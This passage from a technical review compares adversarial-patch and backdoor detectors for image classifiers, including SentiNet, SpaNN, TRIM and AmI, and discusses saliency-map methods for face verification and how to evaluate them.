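| --- | --- | --- |
| Face recognition, trigger, noise as inert pattern | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Face recognition, trigger, checkerboard as inert pattern | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Road signs, backdoor in the form of a yellow flower | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| ImageNet, one patch | 98.5% | 95.3% |
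| ImageNet, two patches | 99.2% | 95.3% |
| Average of the above | 96.22% | 95.36% |
| ImageNet, printed patch on video | 93.7% | 90.2% |

The main results are averages that count two of the three models twice. Counting each model once lowers the averages for both measures to about 94%. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result on road signs to that network's coarser Grad-CAM grid, which probably made the regions include irrelevant parts of the sign. If one in 1,000 images were an attack, only about 2% of alarms would be real at the average rates.

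SentiNet's test of the printed patch used video of a banana, filmed with and without the patch beside it. The unprotected model classified all 610 clean frames correctly and was fooled in all 541 frames with the patch. A majority vote over every ten frames would have corrected SentiNet's errors throughout the video. This shows that the method can work on camera footage with changing angles, but because all 1,151 frames show the same banana, they amount to far fewer independent tests.

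SentiNet identifies a patch by pasting suspect regions onto other pictures and measuring the effect. The Grad-CAM map isn't enough on its own, because it highlights something in nearly every photograph, including clean ones, and a bright spot on a dog's head looks much like a bright spot on a patch. The map narrows the image to a few regions worth testing. It doesn't have to be very precise for this, but if it misses the patch altogether, SentiNet tests the wrong region.

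### Attackers who know about SentiNet

An informed attacker might therefore try to keep the patch from showing up in the saliency map. Chou and colleagues found that an attacker who can alter the whole image can produce almost any Grad-CAM map, but one who can only add a patch cannot. When they confined the changes to one corner, the highlighted area stayed near that corner.

Chou and colleagues also made patches meant both to fool the model and to stay hidden from Grad-CAM, with different weights on the two goals. Patches that did better at one goal did worse at the other, and at the best balance about 10% of attempts achieved both. None of the detectors in the previous section has a comparable test. However, a 10% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 65%. Chou and colleagues also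 considered attacks on the segmentation step, but they did not test them and mainly argue that they would be difficult. Subramanya and colleagues showed that patches can fool a model without Grad-CAM highlighting them, so a region that the map does not highlight may still be the cause of the error.

SentiNet has other weaknesses. A patch made for one image may do nothing when pasted onto others, and so pass the test. A very large patch hides the objects underneath, just as the whole dog does in the example. Attacks made of separate pieces may also be a problem, although SentiNet found both patches 97.4% of the time in the two-patch test. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) similarly criticises saliency-based defences in general for assuming that triggers are local and reusable. Blended triggers, which spread faintly over the picture, often get past them. SentiNet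 also takes about 2.5 seconds per image, which is too slow for a self-driving car.

### SpaNN and the problem of a single threshold

Like SentiNet with its 15% cutoff, many patch detectors use a fixed threshold. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) argue in *SpaNN* that this makes them brittle. They added one, two or four patches to 3,334 ImageNet photographs and counted the feature-map cells whose activation exceeded a chosen fraction of the maximum. Whether the count separated clean from attacked images depended on the fraction.

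Suppose activations reach 4 in ordinary parts of a picture and 10 on a patch. A threshold of half the maximum keeps every cell above 2 in the clean image, but only cells above 5 in the attacked image, all of them on the patch. A threshold near zero keeps almost every cell in both images, and one near the maximum keeps only a few in each. The useful range in between varies with the model and the data. In addition, an attacker who knows the threshold only has to make the image look normal at that one value.

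SpaNN adds up the feature maps of the first convolutional layer into one grid and marks the cells that reach each of 20 thresholds, from 0 to 95% of the grid's maximum in steps of 5%. At each threshold, the clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups neighbouring marked cells and discards isolated ones. SpaNN then records four numbers: how many cells are marked, how many clusters they form, the average distance between cells within a cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters. A small neural network turns the resulting 80 numbers into a single score for how likely it is that the image contains an attack, but this score doesn't show where the patch is.

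The table compares SpaNN's accuracy with that of Themis, an earlier detector that looks for a dense region at one threshold, covers it and checks whether the model's output changes. The tests use equal numbers of clean and attacked images and include only successful attacks. In the object-detection tests, the patches are meant to stop the model from detecting people or objects.

| Test | SpaNN | Themis |
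| --- | --- | --- |
| Classification, ImageNet, one patch | 96.66% | 97.66% |
| Classification, ImageNet, two patches | 96.64% | 63.90% |
| Classification, ImageNet, four patches | 97.33% | 57.79% |
| Object detection, INRIA (people), one patch | 90.15% | 87.88% |
| Object detection, INRIA, two patches | 95.08% | 92.62% |
| Object detection, Pascal VOC, one patch | 86.13% | 80.45% |
| Object detection, Pascal VOC, two patches | 91.15% | 83.52% |

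SpaNN's accuracy is at least 96.64% for classification, including tests on CIFAR-10, and at least 86.13% for object detection. Themis is slightly better on ImageNet images with a single patch but much worse on those with several, presumably because the patches it leaves uncovered can still fool the model. The classification patches were made separately for each image, so SpaNN can detect a type of attack that SentiNet's pasting test may miss.

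SpaNN works with first-layer activations and uses no gradients, so its grid is not a saliency map in the usual sense. A high activation means that part of the picture strongly matches the first layer's filters, whether or not the later layers use it. SpaNN can therefore also detect patches that fail to fool the model. Its accuracy on failed single-patch attacks on ImageNet was 96.35%, while the accuracy of Themis, which relies on a change in the output, fell to 59.20%. But SpaNN's success is not evidence that saliency maps reveal what caused a model's answer.

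Byrd Victorica and colleagues also tested an informed attacker, using single patches on the INRIA photographs. They trained the patches both to fool the object detector and to lower SpaNN's score, and tried seven weights on the second goal. As the weight increased, the patches lost their effect on the object detector faster than SpaNN lost its ability to detect them. This is the same trade-off as with SentiNet, though the test covers only one task and one type of attack. Thresholding and clustering also have derivatives of zero almost everywhere, which can make a patch detector look more robust to gradient-based attacks than it is.

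SpaNN's main practical drawback is that it needs retraining for each dataset. Training it only on clean images lowered its accuracy in most tests. With 20 thresholds, accuracy on single patches fell from 96.6% to 93.8% on ImageNet and from 95.7% to 84.2% on Pascal VOC.

### Removing the suspect region

A defence that can locate a trigger may be able to remove it and recover the right answer. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026) describes TRIM, which does this without gradients. TRIM applies leave-one-out to segments of the image instead of pixels. It replaces one segment at a time with plausible filler and runs the model again. If the predicted class changes, TRIM treats the segment as suspicious, and at the end it replaces all suspicious segments together.

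On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average success rate of five backdoor attacks from 97.94% to 3.77%. On ten ImageNet classes, the rate fell from 78.45% to 5.06%. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 91.9% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.6% to 76.8% on ImageNet. Some loss is to be expected, because replacing a dog's head can change the classifier's answer just as replacing a trigger can. TRIM ignores segments that cover more than a quarter of the picture, instead of using a pasting test to tell the two apart. It did worst on triggers that differ from image to image, where 16.34% of attacks still succeeded. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report no test against an informed attacker.

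Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, describe a defence for robots that uses a gradient-based map only after a different signal has indicated a possible attack. They studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and noticed that patches which work across many tasks distort the model's perception of the robot itself. A patch can make another part of the picture look like a robot arm to the model, but it cannot change what the sensors in the robot's joints measure.

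The defence uses the joint sensors to calculate where the arm should appear in the picture, and the model's visual features to calculate where the model locates it. It raises an alarm if the two locations are too far apart. It then computes a SmoothGrad map from 16 noisy copies of the image, differentiating the mismatch between the locations instead of a class score. The real arm also scores highly in this map, so the defence excludes the arm's known position. Finally, it masks the highest-scoring parts of the picture one by one until the mismatch is small enough or the defence reaches a limit.

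In one test, a real robot arm had to put a toy duck in a bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. With the defence on, the system detected the attack in all 20 attempts with a patch, and the arm completed the task in 16 of them. In simulation, the average false alarm rate was 1.7% for one model and 0.9% for another. The recovery suggests that the map usually finds the patch, but Wang and colleagues show its accuracy only in pictures. Hiding randomly chosen parts of the image for comparison would show how much the map contributes.

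The researchers also trained patches to keep the mismatch small, and found that the ones that evaded detection did little more harm than random noise. But the defence detects only attacks that disturb the model's view of the robot. A patch that made the model mistake one object for another would raise no alarm, so the defence would never compute the map.

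## One face recognition detector tested three times

Published results for detectors of adversarial images usually come from the people who designed them. Other researchers have also tested AmI, a detector for face recognition, twice, and the results seem to contradict each other. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) introduced AmI in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*. They started from the idea that a network recognises an ordinary photograph by features a person can also see, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. An attack barely changes these features, so if the network then identifies a different person, it is probably responding to something else.

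To check this, AmI finds neurons in the network tied to each facial feature, strengthens them, and tests whether the network still identifies the same person. It does not draw a saliency map.

### Finding neurons for the eyes, nose and mouth

The network was VGG-Face, which matches a photograph to one person on a fixed list. Tao and colleagues used two tests to find the neurons for a feature, here the nose:

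- Attribute substitution: paste other people's noses into a photograph. A neuron passes if its activation changes by more than the median change in its layer.
- Attribute preservation: paste the nose from the original photograph onto other people's faces. A neuron passes if its activation differs from its value for the original photograph by no more than the median.

Neurons that pass both tests are the "witnesses" for the nose. Here is an invented layer with five neurons:

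| Neuron | Change with a new nose | Change with the same nose on a new face | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | Both |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | Substitution |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | Preservation |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | Preservation |
| E | 0.1 | 0.6 | Neither |

The medians are 0.4 and 0.5. Only neuron A is a witness. Neuron B responds to the nose but also to the rest of the face, and neuron D does not respond much to anything.

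Tao and colleagues used ten photographs and a majority vote to find witness neurons for the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth. Each layer had fewer than 20 witnesses for any feature, although the layers have between 64 and 4,096 neurons. The researchers swapped noses rather than blacking them out because a black rectangle would reveal which neurons respond to the presence of a nose, which almost every face has.

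To check the witness neurons, Tao and colleagues trained small classifiers to tell from these neurons' activations whether a feature was present. The classifiers were right 93.5 to 99% of the time on photographs from the VGG Face dataset, compared with 83 to 95.5% for classifiers that used the network's summary of the face. But this tested only whether the witnesses show that a feature is present, and they had said that presence was not the basis for recognising people. They also did not compare the witnesses with randomly chosen neurons.

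### Strengthening, weakening and comparing

AmI then runs a second copy of the network with altered activations. Let μ, σ and min be the mean, standard deviation and smallest value of the witnesses' activations in a layer. A witness with activation v gets the new value

strengthened v = v × [1.15 + 1 − exp(−(v − min) / (βσ))]

and any other neuron whose activation exceeds μ gets

weakened v = v × exp(−(v − μ) / (100σ))

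Tao and colleagues set β to 60. A witness two standard deviations above the minimum then becomes 18% stronger, and a non-witness neuron two standard deviations above the mean becomes 2% weaker. AmI also weakens non-witness neurons in the pooling layers by trimming the edges of their feature maps and stretching the rest back to full size. In one layer, for example, it trims a 28-by-28 grid to 24 by 24 and stretches it back.

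If the original and altered networks name different people, AmI flags the photograph.

### The published results

Tao and colleagues compared AmI with feature squeezing, a method from *Feature Squeezing* (2017) that simplifies the image instead of altering the network. It reduces the number of colours or smooths the image, then flags the image if the class probabilities change by more than a threshold. They used 100 attacked images for each attack. Where the table gives a range, the attackers tried two ways of choosing the person to impersonate.

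| Test | AmI | Feature squeezing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 97–98% | 71–77% |
| Patch in the shape of glasses | 85% | 58–73% |
| C&W, few pixels changed | 91–95% | 65–68% |
| C&W, small overall change | 99% | 50–60% |
| C&W, small change per pixel | 97–100% | 37–42% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 91% | 36% |
| The same method in several steps | 90% | 20% |
| Average detection rate | 94% | 55% |
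| False alarm rate, VGG Face | 9.91% | 23.3% |

On 1,000 photographs from another collection, CelebA, the false alarm rate was 8.97% for AmI and 28.43% for feature squeezing. AmI was better on both measures, but if one photograph in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of AmI's alarms would be for real attacks.

Tao and colleagues also tested parts of AmI separately. Weakening alone, including the trimming, detected 89% of the attacks on average, with 7.87% false alarms. Strengthening alone detected 58%, with 2.33% false alarms, but only 8 to 19% of the patch and glasses attacks. So most of the detection may come from trimming and stretching the feature maps, which is closer to feature squeezing than to reasoning about facial features. The witnesses seem to help with ordinary photographs. Leaving out the witnesses for any one facial feature raised the false alarm rate to between 18 and 27%,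 while the detection rates mostly changed by less than five percentage points.

### Carlini's test

Carlini (2019) answered the title question of *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* with a one-word abstract, "No." AmI detected 0% of untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong identity, when each pixel was changed by at most 0.01 of its range. Carlini designed these attacks to fool only the face recognition network, not the detector.

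The 94% and 0% figures are compatible because they measure different things. Tao and colleagues counted attacked images, each with one chance to get past the detector. Carlini counted a photograph as a failure for AmI if any attempt on it got through, and the median number of attempts was 25. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 2.7%, since 0.973²⁵ is about 0.5. AmI would then have flagged about 97% of single attempts, in line with the published rates.

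The count that matters depends on how people use the system. An attacker may get only one attempt at a border gate where every alarm brings a guard. But someone with a private copy of the system can keep trying unnoticed, and Tao and colleagues have published their code.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend counting a defense as having failed on an image if any attack succeeds on it. If one attack beats a detector on half the photographs and another beats it on the other half, each has a 50% success rate, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every photograph.

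Carlini also pointed out that AmI's detection rate of 0% is lower than its false alarm rate of 9.9%. The comparison is a little unfair, because each harmless photograph is tested once, while the attack allowed about 25 attempts to get each photograph past the detector.

The limit of 0.01 favored AmI, since almost all earlier work allowed changes three times as large. Tao and colleagues stated no limit in their paper and gave Carlini this figure privately. The conference still selected the paper for a spotlight, which went to the top 3% of submissions. In the three reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published, no reviewer asked for a test against an informed attacker. Carlini did not test patches, glasses or attempts to impersonate a particular person, so the published rates for those attacks still needed checking.

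### Tuning the detector to the attack

Qian Ma and Ziping Ye, who had no part in the original work, repeated both studies. An early version of their paper, *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023), reported that AmI depends heavily on its settings and can detect Carlini's attacks with different ones. Ma withdrew it after nine days. In the 2025 paper, Ma and Ye used the original code and data but could not reproduce the published detection rates at the default β of 60. They then looked for values of β that would reproduce those rates.

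| Attack | Published | At β = 60 | β that gives the published rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch, first choice of target | 0.97 | 0.19 | 8 |
| Patch, second choice | 0.98 | 0.40 | 8 |
| Glasses, first choice | 0.85 | 0.36 | 19 |
| Glasses, second choice | 0.85 | 0.44 | 16.5 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.91 | 0.66 | 12 |
| The same method in several steps | 0.90 | 0.61 | 14 |

A smaller β strengthens the witnesses more. At β = 8, the witness in the earlier example becomes 37% stronger instead of 18%.

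The operator of a deployed detector cannot tune it this way without knowing which attack is coming. *Feature Squeezing* makes this point, and *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) therefore sets its detection threshold using only clean images.

Feature squeezing has a similar problem. In *HAWKEYE* (2019), a threshold that detected 91% of strong perturbations, with 3.8% false alarms, detected only 58% of much weaker ones. Lowering the threshold until it detected 90% of the weak perturbations raised the false alarm rate to 17.9%. AmI's results at tuned values of β need the same check, but Ma and Ye do not report how many clean photographs AmI flags at those values.

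### What happened at β = 5

The closest substitute is their experiment with Carlini's code. They produced 6,705 perturbed images and sorted them by whether the original and altered networks named the right person. They did this at the default setting and at β = 5, the value they say lets AmI detect Carlini's attacks.

| Original network | Altered network | AmI's response | β = 60 | β = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
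| Right | Right | Passes | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right | Wrong | Flags | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Right | Flags | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Same wrong person | Passes | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Different wrong person | Flags | 6 | 1,320 |
| Total | | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

At β = 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 images that had fooled the original network. At the default, it flagged 10 of 13. But it also flagged most of the images that had not fooled the network:

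- β = 60: 10 of 4,251, or 0.2%
- β = 5: 4,948 of 5,385, or 92%

The stronger setting detects the attacks because the altered network gives a different answer from the original for almost every picture. A detector that flagged 92% of the pictures at random would also catch about 92% of the attacks.

Ma and Ye also showed that, at β = 5, AmI flagged all three images that had fooled both networks at the default setting. At a flagging rate of 92%, it would flag all three by chance 78% of the time.

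Changing β does not affect the original network, so both columns of the table should contain the same number of images that fooled it. Instead they contain 13 and 1,320, a difference that is unexplained. Perhaps the first column leaves out 2,441 of the images. If so, at least 3,814 of the 4,251 correctly classified images in that column were flagged at β = 5, which is still about 90%.

These images were also perturbed, and some operators would be glad to catch failed attacks, so the 92% is not a false alarm rate in the usual sense. But the changes were small and the network still recognised the faces, so I expect a very high false alarm rate on clean photographs too.

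Tao and colleagues reported false alarm rates on two sets of harmless photographs, so Ma and Ye are not quite right to criticize the original study for testing only attacked images. The criticism applies better to the tuned settings in the re-test.

### Why the re-test got different numbers

Ma and Ye conclude that the high published rates came from tuning β. I don't think their experiment shows this, because adjusting a setting freely can often match a published figure, however that figure was produced. Tao and colleagues say they chose their settings on 100 harmless photographs, and the instructions they published with their code do not mention separate values for different attacks.

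The re-test results suggest another cause. Weakening alone, which does not involve β, detected 94 and 97% of the patches in the original study. If it had worked equally well in the re-test, AmI should have detected far more than 19 and 40% of the patches, whatever the value of β. The re-test also flagged only 0.2% of correctly classified images, compared with the published false alarm rate of about 10%, which suggests that some part of the detector had less effect than before.

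The software may be part of the explanation. With the Caffe framework on Linux, AmI detected none of four attacked images. With the PyTorch framework, it detected two of four on a Mac and two of three on Windows. Ma and Ye suspect that the Caffe and PyTorch versions of VGG-Face differ in accuracy. *RecourseBench* (2026) points out that identical code can also give slightly different numbers on different processors or framework versions. Such differences can change AmI's result when two people have nearly equal scores, because they can alter which name comes first. These tests show that results can vary between computers, but they used too few images to show by how much.

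The three tests together do not establish a setting at which AmI reliably detects attacks without flagging many harmless photographs. The original study reports one, but Ma and Ye could not reproduce its detection rates. Carlini's result shows that even a detector that catches nearly every individual attempt may not stop a persistent attacker, which is consistent with the theoretical reasons to expect detection to be hard. None of the tests shows whether the classifier uses something other than the eyes, nose and mouth to recognise attacked faces. Replacing the witnesses with random neurons would be a useful first step towards finding out.

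### What a fair test would report

Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to state what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and then to try to defeat their own detector with attacks designed for it. They also ask researchers to release their code, trained model and all attack settings. Having these would have made the disagreement over AmI easier to resolve.

A fair test would fix β before any attacks are examined, then measure both error rates at that value, using new harmless photographs for the false alarms. It would also report the error rates at other values of β, because a detector can miss many more attacks when it is set to raise fewer false alarms. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), for example, caught 95% of one type of attack at a false alarm rate of 10%, 87% at 5% and 58% at 1%.

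Two studies from November 2026 each do part of this well. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) set their detector's threshold using 50,000 clean images and kept it the same for five types of attack. The detector caught at least 99.48% of each type, with 27 false alarms on another 100,000 clean images. Feature squeezing, calibrated on the same images, detected 21 to 37%. However, all the attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detector.

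In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested their detector against attackers who knew about it. They set their thresholds on clean images for a false alarm rate of about 5%. Their detector caught 39 to 47% of the attacks that limited the change to each pixel, while four older kinds of detector caught at most 2.4% when attackers targeted them directly. Against an attack that limited the total change to the image, the new detector caught 62% on one dataset but less than 3% on the other two.

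For face recognition, the test should also include people who were not in the training data. According to *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026), detectors of attacked face images have worked only when the set of people is small and fixed. AmI's results come from a network with a fixed list of identities, so they may not apply to a phone or border gate that compares two photographs of someone not on that list.

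## Saliency maps for comparing two faces

Face verification compares the similarity of two embeddings with a threshold, so there is no class logit from which to compute a saliency map. The decision also depends on both photographs. The same nose may count towards a match with one photograph and against a match with another, so a map of a single face cannot explain the decision.

### Maps that mark the middle of every face

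John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2023), in *Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization*, applied Grad-CAM to networks trained for three face tasks. Whatever the person, expression or pose, the maps mostly highlighted the centre of the face, around the nose, which is nearly always in the middle of an aligned face photograph.

A map that marks the centre of every face may be correct. In *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) trained a network on only the central quarter of each picture. It correctly judged 99.72% of the pairs in LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild), a standard test collection, compared with 99.82% for a network that saw the whole face. But such a map does not explain why the system accepted one pair and rejected another.

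Grad-CAM has a further problem with face networks. It averages the derivatives over each feature map, which suits networks that also average the feature map itself before the last layer, but face networks usually keep the cells separate. If a feature map has a derivative of 1 at the eyes and −1 at the mouth, the average is 0 and the feature map contributes nothing to the saliency map. Zhang and Günther (2026) make this objection in *FAME*. They also found that in deep face networks, cells at the top of the grid draw largely on the centre of the face, so stretching the grid over the photograph could highlight the forehead for something the network detected near the nose.

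### The gradient of a similarity score

The similarity score can take the place of the logit. Let a and b be the embeddings of photographs A and B, |a| and |b| their lengths, and a·b the sum of the products of their entries. The usual score is the cosine similarity:

s = a·b / (|a| |b|)

To map photograph A, one holds B fixed. Write â = a/|a| and b̂ = b/|b| for the embeddings scaled to length 1. The quotient rule gives the effect of entry k of the embedding on the score:

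∂s/∂aₖ = (b̂ₖ − s âₖ) / |a|

The chain rule then gives the effect of pixel i:

∂s/∂xᵢ = Σₖ [(b̂ₖ − s âₖ) / |a|] × ∂aₖ/∂xᵢ

The last factor describes how the embedding moves when the pixel gets brighter. The bracket measures how far that movement turns the embedding towards B's. Subtracting s âₖ removes any movement that only makes the embedding longer or shorter, since cosine similarity depends only on direction.

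Suppose a = (3, 4) and b = (1, 0). Then |a| = 5, s = 0.6, and the two brackets are (1 − 0.36)/5 = 0.128 and (0 − 0.48)/5 = −0.096. The table shows three pixels with different effects on A's embedding.

| Movement of the embedding per unit of brightness | Derivative of s | Derivative with the lengths treated as constants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0.128 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | −0.096 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 0 | 0.6 |

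Raising the first pixel by 0.1 moves the embedding to (3.1, 4) and changes the similarity to about 0.613, as the derivative predicts. Raising the third pixel only lengthens the embedding, so it has no effect on the similarity.

The last column shows a common shortcut, which Zhang and Günther also use. It ignores the changes in length, and in this example it ranks the irrelevant third pixel highest. The exact gradient is also flawed, because its size is proportional to √(1 − s²), so it shrinks as the match improves. For two identical photographs it is 0, which is another case of saturation, since the similarity is at its maximum and no small change can raise it.

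### Hiding random patches

CorrRISE, from Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, avoids derivatives and needs only the system's scores. It works as follows:

1. Make 500 random masks. Each has ten square patches of 30 by 30 pixels, with random values between 0 and 1. The photographs are 112 by 112 pixels.
2. Multiply photograph A by each mask, and record its similarity to the untouched photograph B.
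3. For each pixel, calculate the correlation between its 500 mask values and the 500 similarity scores.
4. Assign pixels with positive correlations to the map of similar regions and pixels with negative correlations to the map of dissimilar regions.
5. Repeat with B masked and A untouched.

Suppose there are four masks instead of 500, and the similarities are 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. A pixel on the nose that is visible in the first two masks and hidden in the others has a correlation of 0.95. A pixel on a hat that is visible only in the second and fourth has a correlation of −0.32, so the faces tend to look more alike when the hat is hidden.

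A pixel that makes no difference rarely has a correlation of exactly 0. With 500 masks, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.045, positive or negative, and step 4 assigns each of them to one map or the other. This may be why Zhang and Günther often saw CorrRISE mark the background as dissimilar.

Lu and colleagues also ran CorrRISE on a network with random weights to check that the method did not simply mark the middle of the face. The highlighted regions no longer made sense, though the paper shows this only in pictures.

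### Working back from the embedding

*Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) introduced xSSAB, which is faster than methods that use hundreds of masks. The cosine similarity is a sum of N products âₖb̂ₖ, one for each entry. xSSAB compares each product with an equal share of the decision threshold, threshold/N. It backpropagates the products above this share to map similar regions and those below it to map dissimilar regions. A map took 0.24 seconds, compared with about 12 seconds for xFace, which covers the face piece by piece and runs the network 2,260 times.

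Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, found the xSSAB maps noisy. Their own method, FGGB, keeps the entries separate for longer:

1. Backpropagate each entry of A's embedding on its own, which gives N gradient maps.
2. Drop the signs and scale each map to the same overall size, so that no entry disappears because its derivatives happen to be small.
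3. Give map k the weight âₖb̂ₖ − threshold/N.
4. Add up the weighted maps. Positive pixels are similar regions and negative ones are dissimilar.

In the two-dimensional example, â = (0.6, 0.8) and b̂ = (1, 0), so the products are 0.6 and 0. Dividing a threshold of 0.4 equally between the two entries gives 0.2 each, and subtracting this from the products gives weights of 0.4 and −0.2. Suppose the first entry's map gives the nose 0.96 and the mouth 0.28, and the second entry's map gives them 0.28 and 0.96. The nose gets 0.4 × 0.96 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.33 and counts as similar. The mouth gets 0.4 × 0.28 − 0.2 × 0.96 = −0.08 and counts as dissimilar.

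Embeddings often have 512 entries, so FGGB often needs 512 backward passes for each photograph. By that count, FGGB does not clearly need less computation than 500 random masks, although Lu and colleagues present it as the more efficient method.

I think a more serious problem is that splitting the score by entry makes the map depend on how the embeddings are rotated. Rotating all embeddings by the same angle leaves every similarity unchanged, so the system makes the same decisions. But rotating the example by about 18 degrees changes the embeddings to (0.32, 0.95) and (0.95, 0.32). Both products are now 0.3, above the share of 0.2, so the dissimilar region vanishes. The maps from xSSAB and FGGB therefore violate implementation invariance, the axiom that systems with the same behaviour should get the same map. CorrRISE and the exact gradient use only the similarity score, so the rotation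 does not affect them.

Zhang and Günther's method, FAME, maps similar and dissimilar regions without using a threshold. It runs an adversarial attack on one of the photographs, changing it in 500 small steps to lower its similarity to the other. The pixels that change most form the map of similar regions. Running the attack to raise the similarity instead gives the dissimilar regions.

### Similar and dissimilar regions

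The meaning of "dissimilar" varies among these methods. In CorrRISE, a region is dissimilar if hiding it raises the system's similarity score for the two faces. In FAME, it is dissimilar if changing its pixels would raise the score. Both definitions may mark a scarf over the mouth as dissimilar. But two strangers' faces differ everywhere, so it is hard to say which region should be the most dissimilar. Zhang and Günther doubt that this question always makes sense, and they test only their maps of similar regions.

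Someone investigating errors needs a map of similar regions to explain a false match and a map of dissimilar regions to explain a false non-match. Lu and colleagues show two false matches in which CorrRISE marked the nose and mouth as similar. They also show a false non-match between a frontal photograph and one taken from the side, where the map marked the eye that was hidden in the side view. These explanations are plausible, but most tests of the maps use similar regions in matching pairs and dissimilar regions in non-matching pairs, so they don't cover the maps needed to investigate errors.

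### Deletion and insertion with pairs

Lu and colleagues adapted the deletion test to face verification by measuring the system's accuracy on a whole test collection after each round of pixel removals. The insertion test starts with blank pictures and adds the highest-scoring pixels first. Each test's score is the average accuracy over all steps, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

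The table gives results for similar regions on LFW from both 2024 papers. The second paper blurs all the maps before testing because gradient methods produce scattered specks. MinusPlus is another method that removes and adds parts of the face.

| Method | Deletion, first paper | Insertion, first paper | Deletion, blurred maps | Insertion, blurred maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 50.7% | 65.0% | | |
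| xFace | 35.2% | 80.0% | 25.7% | 86.8% |
| MinusPlus | 30.0% | 85.2% | 29.6% | 83.3% |
| CorrRISE | 23.3% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 86.8% |
| xSSAB | | | 26.0% | 84.5% |
| FGGB | | | 24.2% | 86.3% |

CorrRISE led xFace by 12 percentage points on deletion in the first paper and by about one in the second. On insertion, its lead of nearly six points disappeared. The two papers used slightly different recognition networks, but blurring more likely explains the smaller gaps, since it also improved most maps' scores in the tests by Song and colleagues.

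For dissimilar regions in non-matching pairs, the differences on deletion were much larger: 44.0% for FGGB, 49.7% for xSSAB, 75.5% for xFace and 81.4% for CorrRISE. On insertion, xSSAB was slightly ahead of FGGB, though both round to 93.4%. I would not read too much into the deletion scores, because the published procedure removes pixels from every picture in the collection, including both faces in a pair. When explaining CorrRISE, Lu and colleagues warn that a system may accept two unrelated faces as a match if both are masked. Some maps may therefore score well because the deletions they guide quickly leave two different faces similarly blank.

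Zhang and Günther changed only one photograph of each pair. Their hardest comparison of head poses paired frontal photographs with side views, with these results for a 101-layer network:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 85.2% |
| Grad-CAM with a separate weight for each cell | 59.3% | 94.4% |
| FGGB | 58.7% | 90.9% |
| CorrRISE | 56.3% | 96.1% |
| FAME | 55.8% | 96.2% |

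Using separate weights removes most of Grad-CAM's disadvantage, as expected if the objection to averaging is right. FAME and CorrRISE perform almost equally well, and CorrRISE had the better deletion score on blurry surveillance photographs taken from far away.

Neither team reports how a random map would score. Ozturk and colleagues do, but they measure average similarity instead of accuracy. On LFW, a random map scored 0.658 on both tests. xSSAB was clearly better on deletion (0.481) but not on insertion (0.660). For frontal photographs paired with side views, its insertion score was below the random map's. xFace beat the random map on both deletion (0.282) and insertion (0.787).

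### Changing a known part of the face

A test with a known answer can avoid some of these problems. Huber and colleagues created Patch-LFW, a collection of face pairs altered to cause recognition errors. They pasted 27 small patches from a stranger's face into one photograph of each matching pair. For non-matching pairs, the patches came from the other photograph in the pair. The patches raised the false non-match rate of ArcFace, a widely used recognition model, from 0.5% to 60.6% and its false match rate from 0.5% to 66.0%.

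They then restored the original pixels in the order given by each map. A good map highlights the pasted patches, so the errors disappear quickly. The area under the curve of false matches was 12.96 for a random order, 8.34 for xSSAB and between 4.58 and 6.86 for three versions of xFace. xFace, the slower method, therefore explained these errors better than xSSAB, and both did better than chance.

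Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, had earlier designed a stricter test, the inpainting game. They argue that maps for pairs of faces nearly always mark the eyes and nose, so they ask why a photograph matches one person rather than another. Each puzzle has three photographs: the probe, which is the face to identify; the mate, another picture of the same person; and the non-mate, a copy of the mate with one region redrawn by software. If that region is the nose, only the nose can explain why the probe matches the mate and not the non-mate.

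The test proceeds in four steps:

1. The saliency method marks the pixels of the probe that favour the mate over the non-mate.
2. The researchers replace the marked pixels with pixels from a second version of the probe, in which software has redrawn the same region. The saliency method never sees this version.
3. The network decides whether the blended face now belongs to the non-mate. If it does, the map found enough of what mattered.
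4. Marked pixels outside the redrawn region count as false alarms.

Williford and colleagues made 3,648 puzzles from photographs of 95 people, each with one of eight regions of the face redrawn. The networks still recognized most of the redrawn faces as the same person. The researchers removed the puzzles in which a 101-layer network could not tell the redrawn face from the original, which left 543. The table shows how often this network identified the blended face as a different person, at two false alarm rates.

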